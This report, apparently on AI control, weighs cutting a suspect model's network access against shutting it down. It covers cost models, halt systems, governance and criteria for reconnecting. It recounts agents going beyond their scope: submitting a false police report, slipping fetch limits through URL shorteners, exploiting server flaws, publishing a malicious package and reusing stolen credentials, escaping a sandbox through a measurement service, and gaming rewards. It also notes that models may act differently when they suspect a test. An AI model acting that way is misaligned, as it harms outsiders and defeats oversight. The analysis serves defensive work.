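| No restriction | Downloads any version | Opens any page, including a fault report from last night | Text on a screen and a post in the team's chat |
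| Allowlist | Downloads it if the package site is on the list | Reads the official manual, but not a stranger's blog post about the same error | Text on a screen, and the chat if the list includes it |
| Offline copy | Installs a version that staff have stored | Reads the pages as they were when staff saved them | Text on a screen |
| Full air gap | Installs it from a disk that someone brought in | Reads only what is on the disk | Text on a screen inside the gap; someone carries the finished code out |

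In every row, the agent can still read the old program, rewrite it and run its tests, which is most of the job. The restrictions affect how often the agent gets stuck and how long it then waits.

The offline copy fails if the new version of the library came out after staff made the copy. They can avoid this by saving the library and its manual on the morning the work starts. It is harder to prepare for a page nobody expected the agent to need, such as an explanation of an error that appears only when the new library is used with a particular database. An agent with open access finds the page in seconds, but one with an offline copy or behind an air gap has to describe what it needs and wait for a person to fetch it.

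If that happens three times and each request takes two hours, the job loses most of a working day. A developer can reduce the wait by letting the agent work on other parts of the program and send its requests in batches. With a suspect model, the person who fetches the pages should also choose where to get them, since the model could hide a message in an address it supplies.

The full air gap adds a delay at the end because someone must review the new code before it leaves. That review is also worthwhile under the other arrangements if the code comes from a suspect model and will run on a connected machine.

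### Anthropic and OpenAI cut live access

In October 2026, two leading developers decided they could do without live network access in some of their own work. Both acted because their models kept taking unrequested actions on real websites. Neither had announced that it suspected a particular model of hostile aims.

Anthropic acted first, on 9 October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups its findings into four kinds of behaviour. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get past limits in its fetch tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

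Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that one of the forms went to the Philadelphia police and contained false information about a murder. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal effects and were much less serious than the break-ins it had reported in July and September. It still turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident it can control its agents. Сизов adds that Anthropic considers its alignment training still insufficient for skills such as search and computer use.

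Anthropic saw these actions in internal use as well as in evaluations, but the network cut applies only to evaluations. A cut disrupts a company least during evaluations, because no employee or customer is waiting for the result.

The UK AI Security Institute had made a similar change by ending live internet access as standard in its cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one of the institute's tests, in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, as was then its standard practice. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

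On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models without live internet access, citing the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet infrastructure security. Kitson reports that the restriction will stay until stronger security measures exist. It applies to research, which OpenAI distinguishes from customers' use of its released models, partly because a model in development may not have finished its safety training.

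OpenAI kept some outside links because its facilities need them to collect performance measurements, keep logs and manage authentication (checking who is allowed to use a system). A model could also use any of these links to get out. Huxiu describes a test in which OpenAI gave an agent full control of the machine beneath its sandbox to see whether the outer barriers would hold. The agent used a permitted connection to the measurement service to have outside addresses opened on its behalf.

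In July, right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused all frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then examined the remaining kinds of work one at a time. It reports great cost and delays to its research, without giving a figure. Some of that came from rebuilding, which only has to be done once, so a developer that prepares an offline environment in advance should lose less.

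Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in October that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect require research teams to work inside them. He was unsure that the added security would justify the overhead. This is a serious objection to a full air gap, which cuts off staff as well as models. It applies much less to offline training, in which the models lose web access but researchers can still work remotely.

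### Less realistic tests

Cutting the network also removes a way to find out what a model does with real access. Three of the four behaviours that Anthropic reported involved a server with a flaw, a form whose submissions someone would read, or data available only for a fee. Saved pages include none of these, so a model might pass every test on them and still submit a false report to the police once it is online.

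Developers can rebuild some of these tasks offline. A copied website can include a police report form that sends nothing, or a paid database with weak access controls, and an attempt to misuse either would harm nobody. But the designers have to think of each temptation in advance. During limited internal use of a long-running model, OpenAI found failures that its existing tests had not captured. The company paused access and turned those failures into new tests. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

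A model may also detect that it is browsing a copy of the web. The newest page may be months old, a comment it posts may vanish, or a site may lack the thousands of small errors and advertisements found on a real one. Technical details such as security certificates can also reveal the copy. When a developer's proxy stands in for every website, the certificates come from an unfamiliar issuer.

Models already draw conclusions from such details, and they can be wrong. Fortune (2026) reports that when Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package, it had concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the certificates. The package was online for about an hour, long enough for a security company's malware scanner to install it, and Claude then used that company's credentials.

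If a model believes the web is fake, its behaviour in a test can be worse or better than it would be online. It may act more recklessly because it thinks nothing is at stake, as Claude did in that case. A suspect model trying to appear trustworthy may behave better because it assumes somebody is watching. Bad behaviour on an offline copy is therefore a reason to investigate, but good behaviour is weak grounds for reconnecting the model.

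Making the copy more convincing helps with this, but if a developer routinely presents copies as the real web, models may learn to treat the real web as a copy. Anthropic advises outside testers to make no false claims about the internet, which avoids that risk.

### What safety researchers lose

Researchers studying a suspect model may ask it to survey recent papers on deception, write and run an experiment, or search for weaknesses in the software that confines it. Without a live network, the survey can cover only papers that somebody has saved, and the search for weaknesses may miss newly published flaws. Most work on the model's internal activity needs only the weights and can continue behind an air gap.

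Broad restrictions can also stop safety experiments. OpenAI's pause in July covered any run that could execute code or use internet tools, whatever its purpose, so it presumably stopped safety experiments that needed either. Restrictions also make research harder for outsiders. Wijk and colleagues worked on OpenAI's premises to study the July transcripts. If nobody could reach a model remotely, outside researchers would have to make a similar visit for every live experiment, and few independent groups have the staff for many visits.

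A weaker model that the developer trusts can recover part of what researchers lose. It can search the live web and save pages, which staff check for hidden instructions before passing them to the suspect model. The researchers should write the search requests themselves, since requests from the suspect model would give it a way to direct a connected system. The weaker model will sometimes miss papers that the suspect model would have found, and the researchers may never learn which ones.

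## When to cut the network instead of switching the model off

A suspect model can still write code, solve problems and answer researchers' questions after its network access is cut. The developer therefore loses less than it would by switching the model off, and can restore the connection if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. The cut works as a partial shutdown, and the argument for using it early has four steps.

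1. Cutting a model's network costs less than switching the model off.
2. A developer will therefore order a cut sooner, and on weaker evidence.
3. The cut removes most of the danger.
4. The cut should therefore be the first response to suspicion.

### A simple cost model

Let V be the value of running the model with full access for a given period, such as a year, and let R be the harm the developer should expect from doing so, in the same units and including harm to outsiders. A network cut keeps a share v of the value and removes a share r of the harm. Full operation is worth V − R, the cut is worth vV − (1 − r)R, and switching the model off is worth zero.

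Cutting the network is better than full operation when the harm it removes exceeds the value it loses, or rR > (1 − v)V. It is better than switching the model off when the value it keeps exceeds the harm it leaves, or vV > (1 − r)R. The table uses V = 100, R = 300 and v = 0.6.

| Share of harm removed (r) | Full operation | Network cut | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −200 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −200 | 0 | 0 |
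| 0.7 | −200 | −30 | 0 |

These numbers are illustrative. A company can estimate V from its sales and research plans, and v by checking which of the model's tasks need a connection. It knows much less about r, which depends on flaws nobody has found yet and on what the model would try to do. In this example, a fairly small error in r leads to the wrong decision.

The formulas also show that cutting the network can be the best option only if v + r is greater than 1. If a model's only job is to serve customers online, v is close to zero, and a cut has nearly the same effect as switching the model off but is more complicated. A model that does mathematics or reviews code inside the company may keep most of its value, so even a leaky cut might be worthwhile if the expected harm is moderate.

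### What pauses and cuts have cost

A series of pauses in 2026 is the best guide to what is lost when a model is switched off, though each pause affected a whole category of work rather than one suspect model.

| Pause | What stopped | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, with the largest planned run still on hold afterwards |
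| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some environments |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, and running them with tools | 20 September to 1 October |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives no figure for the delays to the company's research. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said pausing its most capable models hurts it competitively. If V is a year's value, spread evenly, a two-week pause loses about 4% of V and the September pause about 3%. The real loss could be higher if a delay lets a rival release its model first. Customers noticed little in September because OpenAI kept ChatGPT and its public service for software developers running.

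A good network cut takes more preparation than a pause. In early April 2026, before its July disclosures, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, reassigned some researchers and paused most new product features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. Three months of work from each of the 150 engineers would total more than 37 years, though only part of that work concerned network isolation. Partly because of this effort, Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default.

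Isolating a model also means monitoring it, and OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing that the monitored models use. In the example with r = 0.9, cutting the network scores 30 points higher than switching the model off, so it stops being worthwhile if preparation and monitoring together subtract more than that. Cutting the network takes little preparation if the developer has already built an offline environment, but a developer without one may do better to pause the model while it builds one.

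### How early a developer would act

The expected harm R is the product of two guesses: the probability p that the model is hostile, and the harm H it would do if it were. Suppose H is 3,000, so that R = 300 corresponds to p = 10%. A developer who can only choose between full operation and switching the model off should switch it off once p passes 3.3%. If the developer can also cut the network, with r = 0.9, it should do so at about 1.5% and switch the model off only when p reaches 20%.

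With the option to cut the network, the developer therefore acts earlier, as argued, but also switches the model off later. The delay is reasonable if r is 0.9. If r is 0.7, the developer should switch the model off at 6.7%, and waiting until 20% means running it far too long.

Companies' actions in 2026 give some support to the claim that they order network cuts on weak evidence. Anthropic cut network access for its internal evaluations in October after actions that it judged to have had minimal effects. But OpenAI's September pause was much broader, and it followed a breach that OpenAI considered less serious than earlier ones. A company that has recently had a public failure may also be willing to stop work entirely on fairly weak evidence.

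### Halting first, then cutting

Speed is a reason to start by halting the model rather than cutting its network access. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks all of the company's research in which models produce output. It can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. If Control Room fails, the output stops too. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, explains that the stop happens in the system that runs the models, so researchers don't each have to write a stop function. The delay can reach 35 seconds because servers briefly store the result of a permission check, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

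That is a large improvement on the failed automatic stop in September. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic rule triggers the stop. OpenAI now has an automatic rule for a model that reaches the internet. For other suspicious activity, it aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting it. Responders then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an hour could pass before the 35 seconds begin.

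A large group of agents can also produce a lot of output in the 35 seconds before a halt takes effect. OpenAI used 10,000 agents together in its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous math question about fluid flow. If each agent wrote 50 tokens a second, they would produce 17.5 million tokens in that time. Halting the output also doesn't stop a program that the model has already started, which may have its own network connection. The developer still has to block the sandbox's network and look for anything running elsewhere.

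It is therefore better to halt the model first, cut its connections, and then decide whether to restart it with them still cut. With the numbers above, a one-day halt loses less than 0.3 points. Staff have time to make the cut properly because the model can't run again until they finish. An exception is a model whose sudden absence would cause harm, such as one defending a network under attack. A developer might also want to keep a suspect model running for a while to see what it does, but only if the developer trusts the barrier.

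### Harm inside the company

Cutting network access doesn't prevent harm that needs no outside connection. A suspect model that writes code for the company could leave a vulnerability for somebody to exploit later. If it does research, it could report that a safety method works when it doesn't. It could also persuade staff to trust it, or to distrust a colleague who wants it switched off.

This kind of harm sets an upper limit on r. Suppose the 300 points of expected harm consist of 120 from copying the weights out, 100 from attacks and messages outside the company, and 80 from damage inside the company. Even a perfect cut would remove only 220, so r would be 0.73 and the cut would score −20. In this example, switching the model off is better than any network cut if more than a fifth of the expected harm would happen inside the company.

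If review of the model's work by people and a trusted model halves the internal harm but lowers the value by 10 points, the perfect cut scores 10, and keeping the model on is again the better choice. Review is most practical for work that others can check, such as a proof or a small program. It is much less reliable for advice about which research to pursue, since bad advice may look reasonable for months.

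The risk of internal harm depends on how much access the model has. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's models move from an isolated research environment to ordinary internal use before release, where they can reach the internet and the company's Slack, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. If a suspect model is already in internal use, the developer should therefore remove its access to chat and code as well as the internet, in effect returning it to the research environment.

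### False comfort, rivals and pressure to reconnect

Cutting access can also make developers feel safer than they are. If staff believe that r is 0.9 when it is 0.7, they expect to gain 30 points but instead lose 30. OpenAI made this kind of mistake in July, when it restarted its tests behind a rebuilt package mirror that agents soon got past.

MIRI, a research institute that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, argues in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that no list of warning signs will be complete, because a very alien or superhuman system may do things nobody could have expected. MIRI would halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits. The cost model follows the same rule, but MIRI's doubts also apply to the estimate of r. In addition, a developer can restart a model it switched off by mistake but can't retrieve weights that have left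 its network. A cautious developer should therefore use a low value for r and set a date in advance for switching the model off unless new evidence justifies keeping it running.

A company that isolates its best model may also fall behind competitors that don't. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that during OpenAI's August pause, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might call for a pause. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its own training. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that President Trump said in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

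Competition is a better argument against a long shutdown than against a network cut, since an isolated model keeps working. Shared rules would reduce the competitive disadvantage. Anthropic wants a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI has proposed thresholds that every developer would have to justify crossing, though it did not specify them. Coordination also has legal risks. TechSpot reports that public calls by the heads of both companies to slow development had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

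Each task that the isolated model can't finish gives company staff a reason to ask for an exception. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, predicts that competition will create strong pressure to remove restrictions on AI systems in general, and that "people will do everything to undo those restrictions". Small exceptions, such as a permitted website or a stored password, could add up and undo the cut without anyone deciding to end it.

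Conditions written in advance make this harder. Anthropic set strict criteria that each team had to meet before its engineers could leave the security effort, and a developer could likewise set criteria for restoring each connection it removes. The order in which work regains its connections also matters. When OpenAI moved research to its more secure environments in August, it gave priority to safety and alignment work. That is sensible for research in general, but a suspect model shouldn't regain access just because someone labels its task safety research.

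### Who can order a cut

The developer has the most control. At OpenAI, the safety, security and research teams receive the most serious monitoring alerts and are the first to decide. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about moving a model between stages, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Staff on duty need the authority to make an urgent cut on their own, because the model could do damage before a committee meets.

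The company policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also include conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards are inadequate. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own framework had committed it to pausing development once a model reached the "Critical" level of cyber risk, and that OpenAI judged in August that its Astra model had reached that level. But a company can rewrite its own policy, and OpenAI was already rewriting this framework.

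A cloud company that hosts the model can disconnect the machines it owns. It usually can't tell which instance is suspect, so it may have to cut off a whole customer. An outside evaluator can end tests on its own equipment, and Anthropic asks its evaluators to do so whenever a model leaves the agreed scope. The evaluator has no control over other copies of the model, so it can only urge the developer to act on those.

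Governments have little power to order a network cut inside a company. In the European Union, the Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the market, but that may not affect a model used only inside a laboratory in California. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) reports that US lawmakers were working in August to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. If officials could only order models switched off, they would lack the less drastic option of cutting network access.

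Existing rules mostly concern planning and reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally gets around its oversight. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The act does not specify when to disconnect a model.

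The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to protect model weights against insiders, including models that might copy themselves out, and to report serious security breaches within five days. They choose the safeguards themselves, so a company could meet the code with an air gap, a tightly controlled network or something else.

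In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it follows both sets of rules. It applies the framework's risk assessments to released models, and to internal models only in some cases, for risks that come from a model getting around its oversight. A suspect model is one of those cases. In the later *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. Such a law could make a cloud host partly responsible for isolating a model.

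Courts can make a company pay after isolation fails. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The harm R includes damage to outsiders, which a company might ignore because others bear it. Such lawsuits give the company a financial reason to count that damage.

### Evidence for reconnecting

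OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

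OpenAI wrote its guidelines for training, but their three headings also suit a decision to reconnect a suspect model. The heading on investigating incidents suggests that the developer should first explain what the model did and why, using records the model could not have changed. Under technical safeguards, the developer should show that strong models have attacked the restored connection and that staff have fixed the flaws those models found. Under operational practices, the developer should name the people who will watch the connection and can halt the model. The case for reconnecting the model would be weak without an explanation of its original behaviour, however good the new barrier is.

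Good behaviour in tests isn't enough to justify reconnecting a model. In the example with r = 0.9, the developer should restore full access only when p, the probability that the model is hostile, falls below about 1.5%. If p starts at 10%, new evidence must be more than seven times as likely to come from a harmless model as from a hostile one. If a harmless model always passes the tests and a hostile one passes half the time by hiding its aims, a pass lowers p only to about 5%. To justify reconnection, the tests would have to catch more than 86% of hostile models. Repeating them wouldn't help much if a hostile model can recognise them every time.

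Before a model leaves the research environment, OpenAI requires tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. Some of these tests replay past work with Codex. A suspect model may already have passed them, so the developer needs new tests based on the behaviour that caused the suspicion. OpenAI built such tests for its long-running model in July.

The developer can restore access one connection at a time. Suppose restoring access to a software documentation site adds 5 points of value. With R = 300, this is worthwhile only if it reduces r by less than about 1.7 percentage points. A read-only copy of the site might meet that condition, but a site where the model can post text probably wouldn't. The developer should wait and check the traffic after restoring each connection, because restoring several at once would make it harder to find the cause of any new problem.

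Sometimes it is better never to reconnect that version of the model. TechSpot reports that after the September breach, OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run with more work on alignment. OpenAI already penalised this kind of escape in training, so repeating the same training would have been hard to justify. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began to game its rewards, then resumed from a version saved before the problem appeared. A developer loses little training by going back if it can tell when the behaviour began. If it can't, it may have to start again from a much earlier version and keep the suspect one offline for study.
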